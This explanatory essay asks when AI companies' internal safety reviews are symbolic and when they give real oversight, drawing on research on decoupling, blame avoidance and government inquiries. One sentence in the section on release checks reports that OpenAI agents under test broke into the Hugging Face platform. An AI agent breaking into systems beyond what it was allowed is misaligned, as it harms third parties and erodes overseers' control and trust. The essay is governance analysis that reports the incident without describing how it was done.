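# When internal AI safety reviews are symbolic and when they are real oversight

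## What is an internal safety review, and what would make it symbolic?

An internal safety review is an examination of an AI company's models, practices or incidents that the company itself sets up or commissions. Developers of the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold these reviews before releasing a model, after something goes wrong, or year-round in a board committee. Many reviews apply a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now backs part of them. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

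A company that reviews its own safety wants to find out whether its models or conduct are dangerous, and it also wants customers, investors and governments to believe they are not. One review can do both, but a review can also only protect the company's reputation. An outsider who sees only a committee and a press release will have trouble telling which kind of review took place.

### Five kinds of review

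The most routine check is the one before a release, and management sets it up. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends the safeguards that a new model needs, and top management approves or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes the evidence, which comes from standard evaluations, attempts by human experts to get the model to behave dangerously, and tests by outside parties. The final decision is a holistic judgement of all this evidence. The company writes down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If the risk is too high, it commits to holding the model back until further safeguards reduce it. Under these rules the check can stop a release, but the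 advisory group can only recommend this, and the decision lies with managers who presumably also want the release.

The company can also rewrite the rules of the check. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the old one. OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Anthropic involves more people in the decision. According to the commentator Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, big advances in capability can be vetoed by senior executives, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose some of the company's directors. He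 also thinks that because the policy is so flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time, its central principle is trust.

A standing board committee remains in place beyond any single release or accident. The board of directors appoints it, and management reports to it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, is assigned to oversee management's decisions on safeguards. In any company, how much oversight such a committee provides depends on whether it learns of decisions before they take effect and whether it has the authority to reverse them.

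The investigation after an incident usually starts with the company's own staff. At OpenAI, automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press can raise the alarm. Response teams then look for the root cause and the extent of the damage, and they can act immediately to contain it. Longer-term repairs follow. A written retrospective is optional, since the company "may" conduct one "if needed". OpenAI also determines whether the law requires it to report the incident. After a grave incident, a board can choose to transfer the investigation from staff to a special committee or to outsiders.

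An outside advisory board is a group of people whom the company invites to advise it but does not employ. OpenAI announced its Frontier Risk Council in December 2025. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners on the council would work closely with the company's teams. Her short report mentions no power over releases. Advisory boards normally have no such power. They receive what the company decides to show them and give advice.

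Last, a company or its board can commission a review from a law firm or from an evaluator, an organisation that specialises in testing AI systems. The client writes the terms of reference, meaning the questions, period and limits of the review. It gives the reviewers access to its files and staff, and it receives their findings. The reviewers decide only their conclusions. The client often keeps publication control, the right to decide what the public report may say and to redact it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust some control over outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports (Anthropic's own accounts of the dangers its models pose). The trust can now request such a review and must approve the reviewers the company selects. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had separate clauses on the choice of reviewers, their timing and access, the contents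 of their review, and publication and redactions.

Even there, Anthropic makes the selection and the trust approves it. In all five kinds, the body that sets up the review and chooses its members is inside the company under review or close to it. Unlike a court or a regulator, these reviews owe their existence to the company they examine.

### Effect, not motive

A symbolic review mainly affects the company's reputation and has little effect on what the company does. A substantive review can change a decision or a practice, and does so when the findings warrant it. A release check that has approved ten models in a row may be approving them regardless of the findings, or all ten models may have been safe enough. The number of approvals is not enough to tell which, because one would have to know what the company would have done with an unsafe model.

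Neither definition depends on what anybody intended. Intentions are hard to see from outside and, more importantly, a review can be well intended but have no real effect, or have a real effect without being well intended.

Sincere people can work hard on a review function that changes little. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Engineers and product managers showed these workers little hostility and said they were happy to help. But the companies prioritised product launches, and an ethics measure that might stall a launch risked going unaddressed. The companies also rewarded what they could measure, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations cut the workers off from the contacts and knowledge they relied on. The sample is small, the interviews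 are several years old, and many of the people the researchers approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Still, Ali and colleagues cite a separate survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out, so the experience is probably not limited to these 25 people.

Reorganisations also show how little outsiders can learn from an organisation chart. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and spread the work across existing teams. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team, and that strong research leaders for each risk area all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts largely agree on who does the work, but neither establishes whether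 the change weakened the checks.

The broadest evidence on motive comes from outside the AI industry. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 169 interviews with executives at 17 multinational corporations and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, investors and regulators. The study matched firms by industry so that each group included at least one that practised its social-responsibility policy and one that mostly just professed it. The gap between policy and practice tended to be deliberate when outsiders could not see what went on inside a firm, and it depended on what managers thought was in the firm's interest. When outsiders wanted incompatible things, policies failed without anyone planning it, because managers interpreted the situation differently and local units acted independently. Both conditions plausibly apply to AI companies, since outsiders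 see little of their work and investors, governments and safety researchers ask them for different things. An empty review at an AI company therefore does not by itself show that anyone planned it that way.

A symbolic gesture can also become a real practice. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) draws on research about "aspirational talk", a firm's public promise to close the gap between what it professes and what it does. Managers may make the promise only because critics have exposed that gap. Once the promise is public, critics can hold them to it, and the managers are morally trapped into doing some of what they announced. A safety committee founded for publicity could come to exercise real oversight this way. The paper is a short theoretical comment and does not estimate how often this happens.

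*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, makes much the same distinction. Critics use the term "ethics washing" when a company advertises its ethics to improve its reputation. High-level principles are the easiest measure to use this way, but a measure counts as ethics washing only when the company's regular practice doesn't match the principle.

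### Decoupling

Sociologists call that gap decoupling. The classic account, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), tries to explain why organisations keep so many offices, policies and procedures that have little to do with how the work gets done. They argue that society has fixed ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these ideas myths, because people take them for granted whether or not they improve the work. Adopting them gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings in money and improves its chance of survival, and leaving them out makes it look negligent.

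The structures an organisation is expected to have often get in the way of its work. It could refuse them, admit that they do not fit, or promise to reform itself later, but each of these would lose it some legitimacy. It does better to keep the structures on display and do the work differently. This can last only if nobody examines the work closely. Goals therefore become vague (hospitals treat patients, which is easier to certify than curing them), managers leave the work to professionals they trust, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and accrediting agencies also accept credentials at face value, partly because that is a more stable arrangement than inspecting.

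Some of their examples resemble a safety review. A company that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. After a plan fails, managers can point to economic forecasts to show that they followed a prudent procedure, even if nobody in the firm read or believed them. A company could use the file from a release check in the same way after an accident.

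Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling where an organization's product is harder to judge. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker has to keep its structure fairly close to its work. A school's product is much harder to judge. By that reasoning, an AI company's safety work should resemble a school's work more than a car maker's, since its product is largely harm that does not occur. This is an extrapolation from a theoretical 1977 paper that argues from illustrations, many about schools and hospitals, and proposes hypotheses for others to test. Meyer and Rowan also do not regard ceremony as fraud. They argue that the confidence it creates may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best in an awkward situation.

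A company can also do everything its policy prescribes without achieving the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling. They distinguish it from the older idea of policy–practice decoupling, in which people don't do what the policy says. They think means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two. As Ali and colleagues summarise the argument, an organisation that ignores its own policy now risks looking immoral, because so many people demand transparency, whereas a policy that it follows to no effect attracts less notice. Means–ends decoupling spreads where outcomes are hard to measure. It makes internal structures more complicated, keeps the organisation reforming itself, and diverts resources from its core goals.

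Suppose a company's safety framework gives its review group five working days with the test results before every release, but in practice the results arrive the evening before launch and the group's chair signs the form from a phone. This is policy–practice decoupling, and anyone with access to the dates on the files could find it. Now suppose another company's review group always gets its five days and reads every page, but the tests consist of single questions in a chat window, while the product is an agent that works unattended for hours with access to a customer's computers. This is means–ends decoupling, and an auditor who only checked whether the company followed its procedure would miss it.

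Haack and Schoeneborn object to using "decoupling" for both problems and want to keep it for policies that are not put into practice. They argue that an unpractised policy is a problem of legitimacy, which persists as long as the audience does not check, while a practice that fails to reach its goal is a technical problem of finding means that work. Whatever one thinks of the vocabulary, they are right that the two problems need different remedies. Checking whether the first invented company keeps to its five days will fix its problem. Checking does not help the second company, which needs better tests, and if outsiders press it too hard to comply with the tests it has, it may find them harder to replace.

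### Blame avoidance, and what scholars of inquiries look at

Decoupling explains how an empty review can last. Political scientists use a separate idea, blame avoidance, to explain why someone in office might want a review in the first place. Blame avoidance is action by office holders to prevent or reduce the blame they receive for a failure. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) starts from the claim that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. They punish a politician for a loss more than they reward one for an equal gain, so a politician does better to avoid blame than to seek credit. Typical strategies include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck, and jumping on the bandwagon. A review can help with several of these. Its terms of reference can leave out the awkward question, its findings can single out one employee, and the person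 in charge can decline to comment until it ends. Weaver wrote about politicians who answer to voters, so the account may not fully apply to chief executives, who answer to other people.

Researchers have studied this use of reviews mostly through public inquiries, which are temporary bodies, formally outside the executive, that governments appoint to investigate past events. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 studies from seven disciplines, most of which are about Britain. The paper uses different headings, but timing, membership and follow-through come up repeatedly because at each of these points the government either keeps control of the inquiry or gives some of it up.

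Timing matters because the government decides whether and when to appoint an inquiry. Appointing one can make the government look decisive while delaying action. Most inquiries take several years and some take more than a decade, and by then the government may have dealt with the problem in other ways or the public may have forgotten it. One scholar in the review doubts that this favours governments, since hearings that lead the news keep an issue in public view. Membership matters because independent members make a report believable, but a government that appoints them gives up control over what they find. It can regain some control by setting narrow terms of reference.

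The last of the three is follow-through, which covers which recommendations the government adopts, whether it carries them out, and whether anyone else checks. Goodwin and colleagues found that inquiries were weakest at this stage. Governments have no duty to act on the recommendations, and even when a government accepts them, there is no formal mechanism to review what it does next.

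## When do governments appoint inquiries, and does it deflect blame?

A government may get most of what it wants from an inquiry just by announcing it. Scholars have offered several hypotheses about what governments want from inquiries. In *If They Get It Right*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006) collected these hypotheses, noted that nobody had tested them, and began testing them on British cases.

### What a government is said to gain

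Four of the supposed advantages come from the appointment itself. An inquiry can take an issue out of politics by making it look less urgent. It can delay the report until after an election, or until the responsible minister has moved to another post or the House of Lords. It can also divert suspicion from the minister who appoints it. Diana Woodhouse argued in 1995 that ministers who call for an investigation appear to share the public's concern, as if they could not have been personally involved. An inquiry can also block other investigations. Rules and conventions limit what other investigating bodies may do, and what the press may publish, while an inquiry is under way, so it can hold off a parliamentary committee or a criminal case that the government fears more.

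Another advantage would come only when the inquiry reports. The public sees judges as neutral, so a judge who clears the government helps it more than any politician could. Gavin Drewry called this "harnessing a myth" in 1975, and it later became known as borrowed authority. It would explain why serving or retired judges chaired about two thirds of Britain's notable inquiries between 1990 and 2005. But the former Labour minister Roy Hattersley pointed out that if the public believes judges, a judge who finds the government rotten will also harm it more than an opponent's speech would.

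These claims need different tests. If an inquiry takes an issue off the agenda, news coverage of the issue should fall. If it deflects blame from the minister, fewer people should hold the minister responsible in surveys. Blocking depends on legal rules, and neither news coverage nor surveys provide much evidence about it.

### When British governments appointed one

Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a British minister may choose to set up an inquiry when events have caused, or could cause, public concern. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), the third of his studies, Sulitzeanu-Kenan tried to predict whether ministers would appoint one. He covered 1984 to 2003, a period he divided almost equally between the prime ministers Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair.

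He left out inquiries into events under a previous government of another party, because an incumbent has little blame to fear from them. One example is the inquiry that Blair set up in 1998 into Bloody Sunday, which happened in 1972 under a Conservative government. Among the remaining issues, he identified 620 that did not lead to an inquiry. Only 6.6 per cent of all the issues led to one. Because inquiries were so rare, he compared them with a random sample of the 620 and then corrected the statistics for the true proportion, a design that medical researchers also use to study rare diseases.

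The main variables were blame, media salience (press attention to the issue) and the government's popularity. Coders ranked each issue by how close the blame came to the government. The most common category was "remote" blame, the furthest from the government, which fell on private individuals, companies or local authorities. He measured media salience by counting newspaper articles. A more complicated index that included each article's length and placement added only 5 per cent more information. He also allowed for elections, who was prime minister, and whether the government had already refused an inquiry into the same matter.

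Short-term blame avoidance, media salience and popularity all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry. This is the best evidence that governments appoint inquiries with their own position in mind, but I would be careful about inferring a motive from a pattern of decisions. Worse mistakes tend to bring a government more blame, and they are also better reasons to investigate. A minister who only wanted to learn what went wrong might therefore make many of the same choices as one who only wanted to avoid blame in the short term.

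### Whether the appointment lowers blame

The first of the 2006 experiments tested Woodhouse's claim. Sulitzeanu-Kenan recruited 474 British citizens from an online panel in July 2004 and randomly assigned them to six groups, two for this experiment and four for another. Everyone read an invented newspaper story about Nerpo, a medicine that regulators had approved and then withdrew too late. He based it on Opren, an arthritis drug withdrawn in 1982 after 83 deaths, and changed the details so readers would not recognise it. He also added a statement that the minister had supported the approval, to give readers a reason to blame him.

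One group read only this story. The other also read that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate "all aspects of the affair". Both groups then rated how responsible the minister, the health department and the drug safety agency were, and judged whether resignations or reforms were necessary.

The appointment made no detectable difference to the minister's rating (p = 0.95, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05) or to any of the other ratings. Readers held the minister least responsible (6.05 out of 10), the department more so (7.11) and the agency most (8.05). Having an agency to take the blame may therefore protect a minister more than appointing a judge does, although the experiment was not designed to test that.

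The sample was not representative of Britain. Sulitzeanu-Kenan dropped people who failed simple questions about the story, which left 399, and reweighted the rest by gender and voting intention to a nominal 522. The weighting added no respondents, but every significant effect in the two experiments also appeared without it. A bigger limitation is that the control group read nothing about an inquiry, whereas a real minister often faces loud calls for one and has to accept or refuse. If refusing makes people angrier, appointing an inquiry could still spare the minister some blame, and this experiment would not detect that.

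### Whether attention fades faster

British politicians use the phrase "kicking the ball into the long grass" for appointing an inquiry in the hope that people will lose interest. In *Scything the grass*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007) compared press coverage of 40 events between 1984 and 2003. Eighteen led to a public inquiry. For the other 22, somebody called for an inquiry in a national newspaper but the government did not appoint one. He counted articles in two broadsheets in two-week blocks for eight weeks after each event.

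Governments appointed an inquiry 3.83 days after the event on average, and within a day in eight of the 18 cases. He therefore often had no coverage from before the appointment to compare with coverage after it, so he asked whether coverage fell more steeply when there was an inquiry.

Newspaper coverage fell faster for events with inquiries, but those events had also started with far more coverage, and heavily covered events lose more of it in the first weeks whatever the government does. The difference in the rate of decline was no longer significant (p = 0.229) when the comparison events had more initial coverage. The match was still imperfect, because in the first two weeks each newspaper averaged 56.0 articles a week on an event with an inquiry and 35.7 on an event without one.

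This may explain why so many observers believe that appointing an inquiry makes a story fade. They see a huge story, then an inquiry, then a sharp drop in coverage, and they credit the inquiry with a drop that would have happened anyway. Across all 40 events, the more coverage there was initially, the larger the first drop tended to be, with a correlation of 0.923. That figure is partly a product of arithmetic, since the initial amount of coverage is used to calculate the drop, but the explanation would be plausible even with a lower correlation.

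With 40 events, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also covered only eight weeks, while most British inquiries take years, so it can't show whether an inquiry reduces coverage by the time of an election several months away. And because the study counted articles, a front page demanding a resignation counted the same as one reporting that a judge had begun work. The finding is evidence against the claim that inquiries make the press lose interest quickly, but it mostly doesn't test the claim that they buy time.

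### Whether a judge's authority rubs off

In the second experiment of 2006, the other four groups read the Nerpo story and then an evaluation of the health department. Two groups read an evaluation that cleared the department, and two read one that criticised it. In each pair, one group was told that the evaluation came from a judge's inquiry, and the other was told that the same text came from a politician's speech. The favourable speech was attributed to the minister and the critical one to the leader of the opposition.

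Readers of a favourable evaluation gave an average responsibility rating of 6.97, against 7.69 for readers of a critical one. The gap was not significantly different for judges and politicians, although it should have been larger for judges if borrowed authority works. This also counts against Hattersley's fear, since the critical judge did no more measurable damage than the leader of the opposition. Because all four groups read an evaluation, the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from praise lowering blame and how much from criticism raising it.

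Readers also rated how unbiased the evaluation was, which Sulitzeanu-Kenan used as his measure of credibility. These were the average ratings out of 10:

| Source of the evaluation | Clears the department | Criticises the department |
|---|---:|---:|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

A judge who criticised the department was much more credible than a politician, but one who cleared it was hardly more credible than the minister. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this conditional credibility, meaning that people's trust in an inquiry depends partly on whether they accept its findings.

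Readers may have had good reason for this. They also rated the critical evaluation as more accurate, at 6.92 against 5.43, and it probably was, since the regulator in the story waited nearly a year to act. If the department had done nothing wrong, the favourable report might have been the more credible one. Sulitzeanu-Kenan raises this limitation himself and asks for replications with other stories.

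The Hutton Inquiry looks like an example of the same effect outside the laboratory. In July 2003 the Blair government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the circumstances surrounding the death of David Kelly, a scientist who advised the Ministry of Defence. During the inquiry, lawyers and politicians praised it as a model for future ones. Hutton alarmed the government by refusing to show drafts of his report to the people it would criticise, and most observers expected the report to damage the government. When it came out in 2004 and largely favoured the government, commentators criticised him. A parliamentary committee later asked Hutton whether he had been a fearless investigator during the inquiry and an "establishment lackey" after he reported, and he agreed with both descriptions.

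The report did little to improve Blair's standing, either. Voting intentions barely moved, and the share of people satisfied with him rose only slightly. But the Hutton case has no control group, and much of the debate after publication was about Hutton's terms of reference and how he had interpreted them. Some critics may have rejected the report because they thought it left out the important question, rather than because they disliked its verdict.

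### Why governments under blame still appoint them

Blame helps predict when a British government will appoint an inquiry, but appointing one did not reduce blame in the experiment or make press coverage fall faster. One possible explanation is that politicians are wrong about what inquiries do for them. They see the same headlines as everyone else and could make the same mistake of believing that an inquiry makes an issue fade from attention.

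Governments may instead gain something that the tests did not measure. An inquiry may block a more dangerous investigation, give a minister a reason to decline questions for two years, or end the calls for an inquiry. A later overview, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), points to a gain in legitimacy while the investigation is running, because people have no findings yet and judge the inquiry by its independence and procedure. Those qualities count for very little once people can read the report. A government could therefore benefit from a respectable process for a year or two and still face a hostile public afterward.

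Critics of the government also want an inquiry, even if they have called the last few a whitewash, because they expect the next one to prove them right. The government and its critics can support appointing the same inquiry as long as each can hope for a favourable report.

The prospect of an unfavourable report should make a government cautious, and a study of Chile suggests that it does. In *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, Cisternas (2026) examined when Chilean governments appointed expert commissions between 1990 and 2022. She drew the appointments from archives and measured critical events with a global database of news reports. Governments used commissions more when the president was unpopular and when critical events were frequent, but less when events were severe or prolonged. Cisternas concludes that governments turn to experts to avoid blame, but hold back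 when giving experts authority looks too risky.

That fits her data, but so would a less cynical account. A severe crisis may demand action within days, which a commission cannot provide, and an unpopular president may have more unsolved problems on which to seek advice. Her models show the conditions under which governments appoint commissions, but separating the two accounts would require knowing what the governments discussed before they decided.

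Hesstvedt and Christiansen (2021), in *The politics of policy inquiry commissions*, studied a different kind of decision, the appointment of policy commissions in Denmark and Norway. They analysed more than 2,000 appointments between 1971 and 2017. Minority governments, coalitions and left-leaning governments appointed more commissions, with some differences between the two countries. Which issues were prominent on the political agenda also explained part of the pattern. So politics affects the use of commissions even in countries known for leaving them to experts and interest groups.

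But most Scandinavian commissions prepare legislation rather than investigate failures. In neighbouring Sweden, only 16 or 17 of the 3,010 inquiries appointed between 1990 and 2016 resembled a British investigation of past events, according to Pronin (2025) in *Public inquiries in Sweden and Norway*, a report for the Scottish Parliament. She attributes Sweden's heavy use of commissions partly to small ministries and partly to minority governments, which must bargain with other parties and interest groups to pass laws. If the same holds in Denmark and Norway, minority governments there appoint more commissions because they need votes, and the 2,000 appointments are very weak evidence of how governments respond to blame for a disaster.

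## Which government inquiries lead to change?

An inquiry that a government appoints to protect itself can still change what the government does. *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama's 2011 book on American commissions, opens with the example of the Robb-Silberman Commission of 2004.

### A commission that shielded the White House and reorganised the FBI

In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress he had found none. Democrats called for an independent investigation of how the administration had used intelligence before the war. Within days President George W. Bush created his own commission, led by the former Democratic senator Charles Robb and the federal judge Laurence Silberman. It was an election year, and Tama thinks Bush mainly wanted to ease the political pressure. The commission's mandate covered the intelligence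 agencies' failures but not how the White House had handled their intelligence, and Democratic leaders objected to this limit at the time. When the commission reported in March 2005, a New York Times editorial called the report a waste of paper.

Bush then ordered the agency heads to tell his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, how they planned to carry out each of the 74 proposals. Over the following months she met them often and pressed them on the proposals they resisted. One was to combine the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism divisions and give the new director of national intelligence authority over their budget, which the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, opposed. Another was to create a national security division in the Justice Department, whose officials disagreed about it. Bush backed both changes, and they happened within about a year.

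Officials at the FBI and the Justice Department told Tama that neither would have happened without the commission. These are anonymous recollections from a few years later, but one came from a senior official at the FBI, which had fought the reorganisation and had little reason to flatter the people who proposed it.

The commission therefore led to substantive change at the FBI and other agencies that answer to the White House. It left the conduct of the White House unexamined, so it was close to symbolic as a review of the president who appointed it. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama argues that commissions can help presidents assert power over agencies, because the reforms they inspire often centralise policy making.

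### Tama's 51 commissions

Many people in Washington expect much less of commissions. Barack Obama once called appointing one "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Earlier research was mixed. In 1975 Thomas Wolanin found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of the 99 commissions he studied. Amy Zegart found that the government had left the vast majority of intelligence commissions' proposals unimplemented in the decade before the September 11 attacks.

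Tama studied why some commissions have more influence than others. He defined a commission as a temporary panel with at least one private citizen, purely advisory powers and a deadline of at most four years. His statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), covers all 51 such panels that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book, instead gives both 1961 and 1983 as the starting year. Tama later extended the data to January 2009, as the description of *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013) shows, and this probably adds to the confusion about the period.

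He measured impact in two ways. First, he checked whether the government had adopted a panel's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. Second, he asked commission members, their staff and the responsible officials to rate the panel's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). He interviewed 209 people. The median panel scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

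Panels had more influence if the government set them up after a disaster or scandal, if the executive rather than Congress appointed them, and if their mandate was narrow. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives averages from Tama's work. The government implemented about half of the recommendations from panels that the executive created in response to a crisis, and fully adopted around 31 per cent of those from panels without a crisis. These figures don't isolate the effect of a crisis, because the first group excludes panels that Congress created and "implemented" may be a looser standard than "fully adopted".

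Tama argues that it is hard to change anything in Washington in normal times, but a disaster makes the existing arrangements unpopular. Politicians then need to do something but often can't agree on what. They can settle on a proposal if a respected bipartisan panel agrees on it. The opportunity doesn't last, so it helps that the executive can appoint a panel faster than Congress can. The executive's panels also tend to be less divided, and a narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and to campaign for the result. Tama notes the irony that commissions politicians form to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those they form to influence policy.

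After a large enough scandal, a government might reorganise its agencies even without a commission's report, and the people Tama interviewed might still rate the commission highly. His case studies address this problem better than his statistics do, because in the Robb-Silberman case he could ask officials whether anyone had already been planning the changes.

In January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a terrorist attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency, but hardly anybody took notice. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the same proposal, and a law creating the Department of Homeland Security passed in November 2002. That was 22 months after the report, just within Tama's two-year limit. If the attacks had come six months later, the law might have missed that limit.

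The ratings are the weaker of Tama's two measures. They rest on two to twenty interviews per commission, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, questions them by comparing two panels. The Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with many quiet improvements inside the agencies. He worked for Aspin-Brown, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the Bremer score is odd even without the comparison. Tama replied that officials would have taken quiet changes into account in their ratings.

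The three conditions are only tendencies. The 9/11 Commission had the highest score, although Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2018 to rethink American cyber strategy, did not even follow a crisis. Within two years of its report, Congress and the executive had wholly or partly implemented 58 per cent of its 82 recommendations. Its staff had turned 54 of the recommendations into draft legislation, and 22 provisions went into the next annual defence act. These figures come from FDD, which houses the commission's successor and so has an interest in the commission's reputation. Still, both commissions kept campaigning after they had reported, which most panels don't do.

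### Who should sit on an inquiry

The usual advice is to have an inquiry run by a judge, or at least by people without ties to a party or the executive. British ministers still largely follow it. Of the 25 chairs in post in December 2025, 23 were judges or lawyers, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report from the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

One argument for having judges lead inquiries is that they know how to establish disputed facts. Another is that a chair's links to politicians can damage an inquiry before it starts. The British inquiry into child sexual abuse lost its first two chairs within months because victims objected to such links. The third, a judge from New Zealand, also resigned, and partly blamed the inquiry's bad start.

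The main objection to putting a judge in charge of an inquiry is that a judge tends to run it like a trial, which makes it slower and more adversarial. Sir Lawrence Freedman, who sat on the panel that investigated the Iraq War, said that most of the Covid-19 inquiry's evidence could come from outside the hearings. A judge may also know little about the policy that needs changing. The UK government agreed in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) that ministers should not treat an inquiry under a judge as the "gold standard". The committee had also complained that ministers rely too much on serving judges, whom the courts need.

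American commissions deal with party ties differently. Presidents and congressional leaders mostly choose people with well-known party loyalties and try to balance them. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama reports that more than two thirds of the panels he studied were unanimous. He thinks it helps that many members are former politicians who won't run for office again. By contrast, Obama's commission on the national debt had 18 members, 12 of them sitting members of Congress, and only 11 of the 18 supported the final proposals. Balance seems to matter too. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the commission on the 2008 financial crisis had six members chosen by Democrats and four by Republicans, and it split along party lines, with all six Democratic appointees voting for its report.

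Excluding everyone with links to the executive has a drawback, because those people often have to carry out the recommendations. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission included four executive officials, so their agencies helped to write its report. Suzanne Spaulding, a member of the commission, said that agencies normally see a report only when it is finished and then take months to respond, by which time the administration is usually over. According to an adviser, the agencies took part because Congress might otherwise pass laws they disliked. Four members of Congress also sat on the commission, and staff thought their committee posts made a big difference. This seems to conflict with Tama's preference for former rather than serving politicians, although cybersecurity divides the parties much less than taxes do.

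Evidence that membership affects results is thin. McKee and colleagues repeat a House of Lords committee's finding that nobody has good evidence on when a judge makes a better chair than an expert. Simply comparing inquiries led by judges with those led by experts would mislead, because governments do not choose chairs at random. If ministers give judges the most bitter disputes and experts the policy questions, experts will seem to get more done.

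The two American investigations of September 11 are probably the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Tama recounts on the political science site Good Authority that the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress investigated first. They uncovered important failures, but the lawmakers split along party lines over blame and could not agree on remedies. The 9/11 Commission then examined the same attacks. Its members were five Democrats and five Republicans who no longer held office, and their report was unanimous. Membership is a plausible reason for the difference, but the commission could also build on the committees' work, and it ran a long public campaign for its proposals.

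Tama argues that most commissions get their proposals adopted through political credibility more than specialised knowledge. But a panel without experts could persuade politicians to adopt a bad proposal. The public may also care less about the format than Tama's theory suggests. Four survey experiments in Miller and Reeves's *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (2017) cast doubt on the idea that people see presidential commissions as more credible or effective. In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's British experiment, participants found a judge who cleared the government barely more believable than a minister. So respected members may matter mostly because they make proposals politically safer for politicians to support, which a survey of the public would not detect.

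### What happens after the report

A government can accept a recommendation and never carry it out, or carry it out and find that it doesn't work. Much of the disagreement about inquiries comes from counting different things as success. Tama counted a recommendation as a success once the government adopted it, even if little came of it, because a commission has usually disbanded by then. Zegart required implementation. Her results are much bleaker, partly for that reason and partly because she studied the 1990s, when there was no comparable crisis.

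The best-known British figure measures how often Parliament followed up on inquiries, not any of these outcomes directly. In 2017, the Institute for Government found that select committees, the parliamentary committees that scrutinise government, had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990 (press release, *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations*). Those inquiries had made more than 2,600 recommendations (Shepheard, *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*). A department might have acted on a report that no committee followed up, but outsiders would have had trouble finding out. A speaker in an April 2025 Lords debate still cited the same figures (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025), so the count had apparently not been updated.

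Shepheard's example of good follow-up is Sir Robert Francis's inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospitals, where patients had died after failures in care. The Department of Health published an interim plan within a month and a detailed plan nine months later. The health committee held its own investigation into the response. Ministers therefore had to state what they would do and answer questions about it from a body they did not control.

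Mid Staffordshire also shows the harm that poor follow-up can do. *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024), by the House of Lords committee on inquiries, describes evidence that the deaths there might have been less likely if the government had implemented the recommendations of a 2001 inquiry into deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Witnesses made a similar argument about the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 and an inquest into an earlier fire at Lakanal House. Neither claim is certain, since we can't know what would have happened otherwise. The evidence that advice was not followed is firmer. The inquest into the London bombings of July 2005 found that nobody had implemented recommendations on emergency radios from the 1988 inquiry into the King's Cross fire.

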